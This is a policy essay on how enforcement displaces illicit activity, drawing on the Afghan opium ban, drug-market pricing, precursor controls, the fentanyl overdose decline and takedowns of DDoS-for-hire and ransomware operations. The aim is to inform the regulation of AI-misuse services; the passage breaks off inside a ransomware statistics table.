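The Taliban cleared most of Afghanistan of opium poppy in one year, while Colombia's campaign never cleared a whole region of coca in more than ten. The Taliban banned the crop in April 2022, eight months after seizing power. At the time, Afghanistan supplied about 80% of the world's illicit opium. Harvesting was already under way that spring, so the effect appeared in 2023, when cultivation fell by 95% according to the UN Information Service (2024). The *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025* (2025), by the UN Office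 on Drugs and Crime, gives the figures for the following years.

| Year | Poppy, whole country (hectares) | South-west (hectares) | North-east (hectares) | Farmers' income from opium ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 233,000 | 169,791 | 4,920 | 1,360 |
| 2023 | 10,800 | 5,316 | 1,573 | 113 |
| 2024 | 12,800 | 1,874 | 7,563 | 260 |
| 2025 | 10,200 | 1,294 | 6,913 | 134 |

Some cultivation moved within the country. Between 2022 and 2024 the north-east gained about 2,600 hectares, less than 2% of the 168,000 hectares the south-west lost.

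More of the opium production displaced by the Taliban's ban probably went abroad. Khattak reports in *After Taliban Opium Ban, New Global Hub Emerges In Afghan Borderlands* that production has surged in Pakistan and Iran since the ban. *Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise* (Bjelica, 2026) includes interviews with two Afghans who crossed the border to grow poppy, one in Pakistan's Balochistan province and the other in Iran's Sistan Baluchistan. The scale is hard to establish. Ariana News' *Afghanistan opium ban shifts cultivation to Pakistan and Iran, experts warn* (2026) describes Balochistan as an apparent centre of cultivation, but Pakistan's government denies that production there is widespread.

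Myanmar became the main known source of illicit opium, and its poppy area grew from 45,200 to 53,100 hectares in 2025, according to World Border Congress' *Myanmar’s opium cultivation reaches ten-year peak*. The UN attributes that increase to years of conflict and economic hardship, so Afghanistan's poppy ban may have had little to do with it. Even if the ban caused all of it, the extra 7,900 hectares would replace less than 4% of what Afghanistan stopped growing. Pakistan and Iran would have had to add more than 200,000 hectares to replace the rest, unless their fields yielded far more opium than Afghan ones.

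Heroin supplies are consistent with partial displacement. Traffickers appear to have delayed the effect of the Taliban's opium ban by supplying customers from stockpiles. Global Issues' *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (2026) reports that seizure data now suggest those stocks are running down, and that the UN has seen early signs of falling heroin supplies in Europe. Criminals may also have switched products. The 2025 survey reports that rising seizures and falling prices of methamphetamine suggest its supply has grown.

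The ban cut farmers' income from opium by 92% between 2022 and 2023. That figure slightly exaggerates the loss because 2022 was an exceptional year, but their 2023 income was still 73% below the $425 million they earned in 2021. The farmers interviewed for Bjelica's report spoke of debts, water shortages and poor returns from legal crops. Those who had long depended on poppy said the ban had taken their income without giving them another way to make a living.

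The latest survey, published in October 2026, suggests that the ban is weakening. The UN estimates that the area under poppy rose from about 10,000 hectares in 2025 to more than 43,000 in 2026, and opium production from about 300 tonnes to just under 1,500. Three-quarters of the crop is now in the north-east. Some farmers hide small plots in cereal fields or behind the walls of their compounds, and others plant and harvest at different times to avoid detection. The Taliban say they destroyed 22,000 hectares this year. They reject the UN's findings, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *UNODC reports rise in opium poppy cultivation, production in Afghanistan* (2026).

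Afghanistan still grows less than a fifth of the opium it grew before the ban, and the UN says it is too early to tell whether this year's increase will last. But the incentive to plant is strong. Opium sells for about $500 a kilogram, up from less than $100 before the ban. At this year's average yield, a hectare would produce about $17,000 worth. As the ban made opium scarcer, farmers gave up more money by obeying it, so the Taliban now have to enforce it against a stronger temptation than when it began.

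ABC News' *UN reports a sharp rise in Afghanistan poppy cultivation* (2026) quotes the head of the UN drugs office urging the Taliban and other governments to invest in farmers' livelihoods. The Afghan foreign minister has asked for much the same. If farmers had another way to earn a living, holding cultivation down would take less force. The Taliban imposed the loss of poppy income on hundreds of thousands of farmers and day labourers, which few other governments could do or would want to.

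### What happens on city streets

Research on ordinary crime is more encouraging. Dávalos and Morales summarise it as showing that complete displacement is uncommon. Some evaluations found that part of the crime moved, others found that none did, and many found a diffusion of benefits, meaning that crime also fell beyond the measure's direct target. *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make an offence harder to commit in a particular place, such as better locks, lighting or cameras. Of the 574 observations in these evaluations, 26% showed displacement and 27% showed diffusion. In the 13 evaluations that allowed a net effect to be calculated, increases in crime nearby tended to be smaller than the direct reductions.

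Police can get similar results by concentrating patrols on hot spots, the few streets where much of a city's crime occurs. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing and crime reduction*, pooled 65 studies of this approach and found that crime in the surrounding area was more likely to fall than to rise.

Most of this evidence comes from small programmes whose evaluators looked for displacement on nearby streets. If 100 thefts a year moved from one street to 1,000 others, each of those would have on average one extra theft every ten years, too few for an evaluator to notice.

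*Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in Bogotá that was large enough to look for displacement. The city randomly assigned 1,919 streets to receive twice the usual police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither for eight months. The direct effects on crime were modest and uncertain, and property crime seemed to move to nearby streets. The researchers could rule out a fall in total crime of more than about 2–3%. Weaker evidence suggests that murders and rapes fell by about 5% across the city. One trial doesn't overturn dozens of others, but this one had a stronger design than most of them, and its results give reason to expect more displacement when offenders are after money. A thief who finds a police officer on one street can steal a phone on the next, whereas a fight outside a bar usually starts from a quarrel between two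 particular people.

### When offenders move

Profit is also much of the reason drug crops move more readily than street crime. A trafficker whose supplier loses a field can pay for another, and a farmer in debt has good reason to take the money. The sites are also easy to replace, since coca and poppy grow in many remote valleys and smugglers have an almost unlimited choice of routes between them. A burglar who relies on one badly lit car park has fewer alternatives.

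The offenders must also be able to move. Afghan growers took their skills across a border, but a teenager who steals from cars near his home may not know any other district well enough to steal there. They also need somewhere safer to go. Friesendorf lists what made other countries safe for traffickers, including governments with little control over their territory, corrupt officials, and security forces busy fighting insurgents. Pressure on one country at a time makes such places more valuable to traffickers.

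A commercial nudify service meets all of these conditions, so a regulator who closes one site should expect many of its customers to move to another. Displacement should be smaller among people who act on impulse. A schoolboy who tries a nudify app because he came across it in an app store may not look for another if the store removes it.

Governments can change some of these conditions. If several countries act together, an operator has fewer safe places to go. If they act against a chokepoint such as card processing, he can't restore his income by moving to a new domain.

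## What does tougher enforcement buy in drug markets?

Enforcement can raise traffickers' costs by forcing them to move a crop or a smuggling route, even if the drugs still reach their customers. In 1986 the drug policy researchers Reuter and Kleiman argued that enforcement reduces drug use by raising such costs, which sellers pass on to users. But tougher enforcement doesn't always raise prices. Cocaine became cheaper in the United States even though the country greatly toughened its enforcement against the drug, so a government can't count on lowering drug use further by paying for more police and prisons.

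### Charging for the risk of prison

Reuter and Kleiman called their theory "risks and prices". *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) compares enforcement to a tax. If police seize a third of all drugs, traffickers have to send 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that users consume, and the price has to cover the half kilogram that police seize.

Dealers also charge for the risk of going to prison, just as deep-sea divers earn more than builders who do similar work on land. If a dealer would want $500,000 to serve a prison term and has a 50% chance of serving one, he will want an extra $250,000 for taking the risk.

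Caulkins and Reuter broke down the cost of supplying cocaine to American users in 1990.

| Component | Share of total cost |
|---|---|
| Wholesale price in Colombia | 1% |
| Importing | 12% |
| Dealers' labour | about 16% |
| Seized drugs and assets | 8–11% |
| Money laundering | 2–4% |
| Packaging, processing and storage | about 2% |
| Compensation for the risk of prison | 24% |
| Compensation for physical danger | 33% |

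More than half the cost was compensation for danger, as was most of the cost of importing. FedEx would have carried a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, while the price of a kilogram of cocaine rose by about $13,500 on the same route.

A street dealer's risks add more to the price of a gram than a smuggler's do, because the dealer sells far less cocaine. Suppose a smuggler wants 100 times as much money a year for his risks as a dealer does, but handles 1,000 times as much cocaine. The smuggler's risks then add only a tenth as much to the price of each gram.

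Stopping drugs at the border may do little to street prices, because the border price is a small share of the street price. Suppose heroin costs $50,000 a kilogram at the border and $500,000 on the street, and better border enforcement raises the border price to $75,000. If dealers pass on only the extra $25,000, the street price rises by 5%. But some of their costs, such as theft by employees, depend on what the drug is worth. If all their costs rose in proportion to the drug's value, the street price would rise by 50%. Caulkins and Reuter think the increase may be somewhere in between.

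### Cheaper cocaine, fuller prisons

Caulkins and Reuter estimate that a cocaine seller's risk of imprisonment was probably more than five times as high in 2005 as in 1985, yet the price of cocaine had fallen by about three-quarters. The price is adjusted for inflation and purity, so if a $100 gram is only half cocaine, a pure gram costs $200. By 2005, American prisons and jails held about 500,000 people for drug offences.

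Most of the fall in price came in the 1980s. A simple explanation for the first half of that decade is that sales outgrew enforcement. A dealer's risk depends on the amount of enforcement per kilogram sold, so if sales grow tenfold while enforcement grows fivefold, the risk on each kilogram halves. Kleiman called this "enforcement swamping". As the trade grew, smugglers also opened new routes, and full-time street dealers replaced people who had supplied their friends in nightclubs.

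Swamping can't explain the later years, when the market had stopped growing but the number of prisoners kept rising. Caulkins and Reuter suggest several other causes but have little data with which to test them. Dealing may have become less violent as dealers and users grew older, so dealers wanted less compensation for physical danger. Dealers who leave prison with a criminal record have few other ways to earn a living, so the people police arrest are easier to replace. Dealers may also misjudge their chances or take years to notice that sentences have become longer, and so not charge for the extra risk.

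Tougher enforcement may still have had some effect. Caulkins and Reuter cite Kuziemko and Levitt's estimate that cocaine prices would have fallen further without it.

Pollack and Reuter (2014) reviewed the research in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* They agreed that prohibition itself keeps prices far above those in a legal market, but found little evidence that raising the risk of arrest, prison or seizure pushes prices up further. The studies were few and measured enforcement in very different ways, so the review doesn't prove that extra enforcement is useless. But governments have locked up hundreds of thousands of people partly because they believed tougher enforcement raised prices. Pollack and Reuter concluded that some wealthy countries should probably spend less on enforcement.

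Caulkins and Reuter had reached a similar view. They thought the United States could halve its number of drug prisoners, to 250,000, without much effect on drug use, and focus enforcement on dealers who are violent or employ children. Their proposal amounts to a managed steady state with much less enforcement than the country had.

### Preventing a mass market

Enforcement may achieve much more while a market is small. Caulkins and Reuter argue that a drug market can settle at either of two levels. When few people use a drug, buyers and sellers have trouble finding each other, and even a small police effort puts each dealer at high risk. When many people use it, they know several dealers, so losing one makes little difference. A tipping point lies between these levels, and beyond it the market grows by itself. In most models this point is low, perhaps a tenth or a fifth of the size the market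 eventually reaches.

An arrest also does more damage to a young market. New wholesalers usually learn the trade from existing ones, so the supply of dealers may lag behind demand. Once the market is established, the remaining dealers can order more drugs.

Once a drug market is established, it is hard to arrest enough sellers to shut it down. About a million Americans sold cocaine each year, or roughly 3,300 in a metropolitan area of a million people. Police would consider arresting a few hundred of them at once a large crackdown, but about 90% would still be in business. By contrast, imprisoning a few key producers seems to have dried up the supply of LSD around 2001.

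If enforcement prevents a drug market from forming, there is no market in which to measure its effect. Methamphetamine was already popular in California in 1995 but not in Missouri, where it had become widespread by 2010. Legal products usually spread much faster, so enforcement may have delayed the drug's spread to Missouri by a decade or more, but nobody can show that it did. Pollack and Reuter note that very few of the attractive new drugs developed each decade gain a mass market. Early enforcement might be the reason, or the drugs might go out of fashion.

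Enforcement's record of shrinking mass markets is clearer, and it is poor. Caulkins and Reuter's main example of a country that succeeded is communist China, which suppressed opium in the 1950s. That campaign and the Taliban's ban on growing poppy both took a degree of coercion that no democracy would accept.

Markets for AI misuse are only a few years old, so this argument supports acting against them early. A government that waited for thorough evidence of harm might act only after the market had passed its tipping point. But a website can reach customers worldwide on the day it opens, so the early stage may be much shorter than it was for any drug.

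### Cutting off the ingredients

Some of the best evidence that enforcement can shrink an established market concerns precursors, the chemicals that become part of a finished drug. Methamphetamine's main precursors, ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, are a chokepoint because few companies run the complex industrial process that makes them, whereas thousands of people can sell the drug itself.

In mid-1995, US authorities closed a company that was diverting precursors to methamphetamine producers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the drug's price then tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, treatment admissions by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and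 arrests were close to their old levels within eighteen months. In a passage reproduced in *It's hard to change a market*, Dobkin and Nicosia say this may be the US Drug Enforcement Administration's greatest success in disrupting the supply of a major drug. They attribute the success to the small number of suppliers and warn that it may be hard to repeat with cocaine or heroin.

Drug producers kept finding ingredients that the law had missed. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) describes how a 1988 law covered precursors in bulk powder but not in tablets. Congress restricted some tablets in 1993, but later laws exempted blister packs, and many small laboratories turned to ordinary cold medicines.

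Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much cold medicine a customer could buy, because it can be used to make methamphetamine. Most also required identification. Dobkin and colleagues compared states before and after their laws took effect. The number of methamphetamine laboratories fell by 36%, but production within the states fell by only about 25%, because most of the laboratories that disappeared were small. They detected no change in price, arrests, or positive drug tests at workplaces and hospitals. Users had apparently switched to methamphetamine from elsewhere, and imports from Mexico were growing at the time. The laws still did some good by reducing the number of laboratories, which produce toxic waste.

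Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, reviewed 26 studies covering 37 interventions and judged 14 of them effective. In one of the studies, Freylejer and Orr disagree with Dobkin and colleagues about prices. They estimate that the state laws raised prices by 30–55%, and that prices would have risen much further without Mexican imports.

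The interventions that failed often aimed at the wrong chemical or at small producers, or left producers another source. A US law that took effect in 1989 controlled pure acetic anhydride, which is used to make heroin, and the price of heroin rose by 93%. But a 2005 rule on mixtures containing the same chemical had no detectable effect, perhaps because heroin producers weren't using the mixtures.

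The count of 14 successes overstates the success of enforcement if the aim is to reduce drug use. Half of the 14 were controls on retail sales, and the review found that in North America such controls closed small laboratories without changing price or purity more widely.

The review's most striking result comes from the United States, which began to control sodium permanganate, a chemical used in making cocaine, in 2006. The price of cocaine then doubled, and the share of Americans who had used it in the past year fell by 32%. Use had barely recovered eight years later. The same research team produced both figures, and the doubling is hard to see in Caulkins and Reuter's price series, which was still falling in 2007, though that series may end too early to show it. Giommoni and colleagues suggest a good test, which is to check whether other countries had a shortage too. They should have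 if the control worked, because every country's cocaine comes from South America.

### Did a shortage of fentanyl save lives?

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid much stronger than heroin, is the largest recent case. American deaths from synthetic opioids, most of them from fentanyl, rose more than 25-fold in 15 years and peaked at 76,000 in 2023. They began to fall sharply in the middle of that year, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate was down by more than a third. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (*Science*, 2026), Vangelov and colleagues argued that a major disruption of supply caused much of the fall. The colleagues include Reuter, Caulkins and Pollack, whose earlier work found little benefit from tougher enforcement.

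They combined several kinds of evidence. The Drug Enforcement Administration reported that the purity of fentanyl powder fell from about 25% in mid-2023 to 11% by the end of 2024. Seizures also fell, and more Reddit users wrote about a fentanyl "drought". Deaths fell in Canada too, and Caulkins pointed out in Maryland Today's *Study* that Canada has very different drug policies.

Vangelov and colleagues suggested, with less confidence, that China had caused the shortage by acting against companies that sold precursors. Stobbe (2026) reports in *Overdose deaths in U.S. have been dropping for over 2 years* that little is known about what China did in 2023. Reuter told him only that "we thought we could make a case". In *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, Midgette and Reuter (2026) acknowledge that critics doubt whether China had done anything effective by June 2023,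 when deaths began to fall, but they also quote the Drug Enforcement Administration's report that many producers in Mexico were having difficulty getting key precursors.

An earlier Chinese measure, a May 2019 ban on the unlicensed production and export of all fentanyl-type drugs, closed one route without ending the supply. *Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care* reports that seizures of fentanyl sent directly from China fell from over 116 kilograms in 2017 to less than 200 grams in 2019. Fentanyl still spread throughout North America.

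In *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026) challenged the supply-shock argument by comparing purity with deaths in each US region. They reasoned that if purity drove deaths, deaths should have risen when purity did.

| Region | Change in death rate, July 2022 to September 2023 (purity up 102%) | Change in death rate, October 2023 to September 2024 (purity down 55%) |
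|---|---|---|
| Northeast | −20% | −49% |
| Midwest | −45% | −48% |
| South | −15% | −47% |
| West | +9% | −44% |

Deaths rose with purity only in the West. Dasgupta and colleagues also found that overdose deaths were more closely correlated with inflation (0.63, where 1 is a perfect correlation) than with purity (0.37). Inflation presumably didn't cause the deaths, but the two rose and fell at about the same time.

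But their test also has a weakness. They had to use one national purity figure for every region, and in 2023 the Drug Enforcement Administration began to sample more large wholesale seizures, which tend to be purer than what users buy. Street purity may therefore never have doubled. In that case, the figures are poor evidence for a shortage, but they don't rule one out. Other measurements suggest that users were taking in less fentanyl. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* reports falling levels in the urine of people starting methadone treatment.

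Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* objects that weaker fentanyl isn't necessarily scarcer, since dealers may be selling just as many bags with less fentanyl in each. It also points out that people who post on Reddit aren't typical drug users.

Many of the critics favour other causes:

- **Naloxone**, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, became available without a prescription in 2023. But Midgette and Reuter note that an early study found only about 9% of pharmacies stocking it, and that Canada had made it available in 2016, seven years before its own deaths fell.
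- **Treatment** became easier to offer when the government relaxed the rules on prescribing buprenorphine, a substitute opioid. The number of prescribers rose from about 42,000 to nearly 54,000 a month, but the number of patients hardly changed.
- **Xylazine**, a veterinary sedative that dealers increasingly mixed into fentanyl, can cause severe wounds. In one set of interviews, 46 of 52 people said they had used less, changed how they took the drug, or stopped.
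- **The end of the pandemic** may have removed some of the causes of overdose. Stobbe reports that the researchers Burke and Jalal found surges in deaths after each round of government stimulus payments. The Cato Institute adds their suggestion that the pandemic killed many of the most vulnerable users early, leaving fewer at risk.

Burke and Jalal expect US overdose deaths to return to the exponential curve they had followed for decades. Friedman, Palamar and colleagues (2026), in *US overdose mortality saw first drop below the Jalal-Burke exponential growth curve*, found that deaths in 2024 had fallen well below that curve, so a return to trend can't fully explain the drop.

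Deaths without fentanyl are better evidence, because they should also have fallen if the end of the pandemic had made all drug use safer. Midgette and Reuter report that these deaths have stayed at 21,000–22,000 a year since 2018, which suggests a cause specific to fentanyl. Dasgupta and colleagues, however, say that deaths from stimulants and other non-opioids fell. The two teams may be counting different deaths, since many people who die after taking a stimulant have also taken fentanyl.

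A change in the fentanyl supply probably saved many lives, though nobody has established how many. The evidence that a government caused the change is much weaker. A dispute between trafficking groups could also have disrupted supply, in which case the lives saved would not be evidence that enforcement works. By August 2025 the decline in deaths had lasted more than two years but was slowing, perhaps because producers had found other ingredients.

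### Harms that enforcement can add

Enforcement can push traffickers towards stronger drugs, because a smuggler who fears a search can hide the same number of doses in a smaller package. *Potency-Enhancing Synthetics in the Drug Overdose Epidemic* describes fentanyl entering the heroin supply from about 2012. It reports that fentanyl and related drugs can be 30 to 10,000 times as potent as heroin, and that overdose deaths rose to unprecedented levels after they arrived. Enforcement may not be the only cause, since traffickers could also save money by replacing a crop with a synthetic drug. Fentanyl could be replaced too. The Cato Institute warns that producers who run short of its precursors may turn to nitazenes, another family of potent opioids made from different chemicals.

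Controls on ingredients can also favour more organised criminals. The Czech Republic restricted medicines that small producers used to make methamphetamine. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that arrests and non-fatal poisonings did not fall, while organised crime became more involved.

Tougher enforcement can also increase violence. In *Calibrating Law Enforcement and Its Purpose*, Felbab-Brown (2014) argues that destroying drug crops often intensifies insurgencies and strengthens farmers' ties to insurgents, without bankrupting armed groups. In consumer countries, a crackdown that raises prices when demand is inelastic leaves dealers with more money to fight over.

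A seizure may also put individual users in more danger. Midgette and Reuter cite laboratory researchers who think that overdoses depend more on how much fentanyl's strength varies than on its average strength. A user whose dealer has gone to prison may buy from a stranger and get a much stronger dose than usual. That dose is more dangerous if he has gone without the drug for a while, because his tolerance will have dropped. A shortage could therefore reduce deaths overall while causing some that would not otherwise have happened. Caulkins and Reuter add that researchers have blamed shortages for more needle sharing, which spreads HIV.

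### Why some shortages lasted

Australia's heroin shortage lasted for years. A gram of pure heroin cost $750 in 2000, $2,250 in 2001 and still $1,500 in 2003. Overdoses fell by as much as 80% within three months. Researchers disagree about what caused the shortage, but Caulkins and Reuter consider interdiction the most plausible explanation.

Police had already seized 126 kilograms of heroin from one smuggling organisation in Bangkok in January 2000, and about 100 kilograms in Vancouver that September, without any clear effect on the market. The Vancouver investigation led them to a front company in Fiji, which they dismantled in October, seizing another 357 kilograms. Traffickers can replace lost heroin at wholesale prices, but they need much longer to replace a trusted company and the people who know how to use it.

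How long a precursor shortage lasts seems to depend on how easily producers can find a substitute. Giommoni and colleagues found that controls usually disrupted methamphetamine for four months to two years, and heroin for two to five years. Methamphetamine producers can change their recipe or move, whereas cocaine and heroin producers have fewer options. The effect of the 2006 control on sodium permanganate may have lasted so long because cocaine producers could no longer use it as a substitute for potassium permanganate, which the United States had controlled since 1989. Such results are becoming harder to repeat because manufacturers now design some precursors to get around the rules.

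Even a short disruption in supply can do lasting good. Some users enter treatment when drugs are scarce and don't return to their old habits. Most people who take up a drug do so within a narrow range of ages, so a teenager who passes through those years during a shortage may never start.

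## How do online criminal markets respond to takedowns?

Takedowns have some effect on online criminal markets, but it rarely lasts long. The owner of a seized website can reopen it under another name within hours, whereas a drug producer who loses an ingredient may need months or years to replace it. The best evidence comes from the market for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working.

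### What a booter sells

Booters, also known as stressers, are websites that sell these attacks by subscription. Prices start at a few dollars, and about $20 buys a month of unlimited attacks. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attack typically lasts five to ten minutes. That is long enough to knock an opponent out of an online game or disrupt a school's online exam, but the attacks are often too weak to shut down a major site. Operators say they sell a way for people to test their own servers. Police believe most customers are minors, and many customers wrongly think what they are doing is legal.

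Booters are most associated with a method in which the operator sends small requests to badly configured machines around the world and gives the victim's address as the return address. Each machine then sends a much larger reply to the victim. Researchers count these attacks worldwide by running decoy machines that receive the requests but don't send the replies. About three-quarters of booters also display a running total of their attacks to impress customers. Because of these two sources, researchers know far more about this market than about most illegal ones.

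Booters are also a fair comparison for nudify services because both are cheap websites whose customers need no technical skill and may not think of themselves as criminals.

### From three weeks to thirteen

In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues modelled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for seasonal variation and a rising trend. They found five periods when attacks fell clearly below the expected level, each following a police action, a court case or the closure of a forum.

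| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Court sentences a man over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

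The longest-lasting effect came after the owner of HackForums, a large hacking forum, chose to close the section where booters (DDoS-for-hire services) advertised and customers compared them. The owner did this after a phone call with an FBI agent. Customers then had more trouble finding a booter that worked. Someone opened a replacement forum a few months later, but it had attracted only about 800 members when it closed in 2018. The call wasn't the only pressure on the market, since police had arrested the operators of the booter vDOS in September 2016 and a huge attack had just disrupted Twitter and Netflix.

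Webstresser was the biggest booter when police closed it, yet the market recovered within weeks because its competitors were still open. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

Collier and colleagues first looked for falls in attacks and then for events that could explain them, so some of the matches may be coincidences. They found no consistent effect from court cases, and other events may have contributed to the fall after the Mirai sentencing. But differences between countries support their account of the takedowns. After the Webstresser arrests, for instance, attacks fell significantly in the United States, France, Germany and Poland but not in Russia, whose citizens have less reason to fear extradition.

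### Forty-nine domains in a day

A much larger campaign began on 14 December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. In May 2023 police seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had reopened after losing a domain in December. Britain's National Crime Agency also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered.

Vu and colleagues could follow the campaign unusually closely because they hosted the page shown to visitors to seized sites, and they logged 20.7 million requests to it. They also used traffic estimates for the booters' old and new domains, four sets of attack records, and thousands of messages from HackForums and Telegram, the messaging service where many booters talk to customers. Some of the researchers had helped the police choose targets, but their findings are not very favorable to the campaign.

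Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 came back, with a median delay of 19 hours. All 11 seized in May came back, with a median delay of 42 hours. The median time between registering a new domain and reopening fell from eight hours to two. Operators were also moving out of reach of American courts, as the share of seized domains that were registered in the United States fell from 88% in December to 69% in May.

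Most customers did not follow the seized booters, sites that sell denial-of-service attacks, to their new domains. The seized domains had received 20,000–25,000 visits a day, and the new ones drew 80–90% fewer. Some customers probably feared another police trap. Others may not have known the new address, because booters had almost vanished from search results and a major site that listed them had closed. Three-quarters of the internet addresses that tried to reach a seized booter tried only one of the seized sites.

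Attacks fell by a smaller percentage than visits did. The table gives approximate weekly numbers before and after the December seizures. The sources count attacks in very different ways, so only the percentages are comparable.

| Source | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoy machines | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% |
| AmpPot decoy machines | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% |
| Alerts from customers of Netscout, a network security firm (UDP attacks, the type booters mostly use) | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% |
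| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 18% |

Vu and colleagues estimate that attacks fell by 20–40% overall. The drop lasted at most about six weeks, after which attacks returned to their old level and, by some counts, exceeded it. The May seizures had no clear effect on attacks.

Even the December figure may be too high, because attacks often dip around Christmas. In the model fitted to the Hopscotch data, attacks fell by about 39% around the time of the seizures, but they had also fallen by about 37% around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The AmpPot data showed no such fall in 2021. Because of the possible seasonal effect, Vu and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound on the seizures' effect.

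Visits to the seized booters stayed low while attacks recovered, so the attacks must have come from elsewhere. Police who watched only the seized booters would have missed the recovery. The two largest booters, which reported more than half of all attacks, had survived both rounds of seizures without growing much. Most of the recovery came from new, small services. In 2018, by contrast, the FBI had closed two of the three largest booters. This may be why Collier and colleagues measured a longer effect from that operation, even though it seized fewer than a third as many domains.

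### What six weeks is worth

A 30% fall that lasted six weeks would prevent about 3.5% of a year's attacks. To keep attacks 30% lower all year, police would need nearly nine equally effective operations. The May 2023 seizures suggest that repeat operations would be less effective. By then, the least committed operators had left and the rest had learned how to reopen.

Still, some of the gains may have lasted. Of the 48 booters seized in December, 23 never returned. Two of their operators openly gave up, offering their domains and source code for sale or looking for freelance work. One wrote that his illegal income was risky and unsustainable. Weekly messages on the seized booters' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 to 300 over two months. HackForums users were more worried about arrest than they had been five years earlier, and fewer believed booters were legal.

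Vu and colleagues think repeated pressure can make booters harder to find, less reliable and less trusted. They would count it as a success if only skilled people could launch attacks. Police can also time seizures for school holidays, when teenagers play more games and launch more attacks, so that a short disruption prevents more harm. *Taking Down Booters*, the researchers' summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, describes a contest without "a single victory point". This amounts to a managed steady state, although nobody has shown how low repeated takedowns can keep the number of attacks.

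Police have continued the campaign on a larger scale. Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* reports that in April 2026, 21 countries took down 53 domains, arrested four people and sent more than 75,000 warnings to customers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* announced eight of the seizures, along with advertisements to deter potential buyers. The department acknowledged that booters "have continued to proliferate" in recent years, although the United States had by then seized more than 100 domains.

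The booter NightmareStresser lost a domain in 2022 but was still operating when the Justice Department seized it again in September 2026. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports an estimate of more than 550,000 users and that court documents linked the service to hundreds of attacks since 2022. *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services* (Markovic, 2026) gives hundreds of thousands of attacks, which is more consistent with that many users. The department would not say whether it had arrested anyone, and if the operators are free, they can open a third site.

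### Drug markets on the dark web

Drug dealers also trade on the dark web, a set of sites that people can reach only with software that hides their location. The markets there resemble eBay, with listings, ratings and many independent sellers. Operation Onymous was a wide-ranging police action against these markets. Collier and colleagues cite research that found it reduced the number of active dealers, and to a smaller extent drug consumption, for about two months, but had no visible long-term effect on the trade. They also cite Ladegaard, who found that well-publicised prison sentences seemed to increase the markets' revenue. Perhaps the news coverage told new customers where to buy drugs.

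In 2017, police used displacement to gather evidence on customers of online criminal markets. After they seized a market called AlphaBay, many of its customers moved to a competitor called Hansa, not knowing that the Dutch police were monitoring its server. Buyers who later read about the operation had reason to wonder who was running the next market. The National Crime Agency borrowed the idea for its fake booters, which it used to try to spread distrust and warn customers, but interest in those sites faded after about a week.

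Takedowns may deter drug buyers less than buyers of denial-of-service attacks, because someone dependent on heroin will look for another dealer, while a teenager who can't find a working booter can give up and play online games fairly.

### Ransomware after LockBit

Ransomware gangs encrypt an organisation's files, often steal copies, and demand payment to restore the files or keep them private. The largest gangs rent their software to other criminals for a share of the proceeds. In February 2024, an international police operation called Cronos seized the systems of LockBit, then the most active gang. LockBit resurfaced within a week, according to Vu and colleagues, but its recovery took much longer. Cisco Talos' *Ransomware in 2025* reports that LockBit fell from first place in the company's 2024 ranking of gangs to 35th the following year. It had recovered by the first quarter of 2026,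 when it named 163 new victims, the fourth-highest total of any gang, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026*.

The operation suppressed one gang for well over a year, but growth in other gangs' activity more than offset the decline. Check Point Research counted 2,122 victims on all the gangs' websites in that quarter, compared with 977 in the first quarter of 2024. *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* (Connolly, 2026) reports that activity has since reached new highs. The gangs list victims to frighten them into paying, so they may exaggerate the number, and victims who pay quickly may never appear.

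Total ransomware payments have hardly changed, according to the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that the firm traced about $820 million in ransoms for 2025, down 8% from $892 million for 2024. But Chainalysis initially counted $813 million for 2024 and raised the figure as it found more payments. It expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million, slightly more than in 2024. Claimed attacks rose by 50% over the same year, so even with that increase, gangs would have earned about a third less per claimed attack.

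Fewer victims seem to be paying. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's estimates of the share who paid.

| Year | Victims who paid |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 78.9% |
| 2023 | 72.2% |
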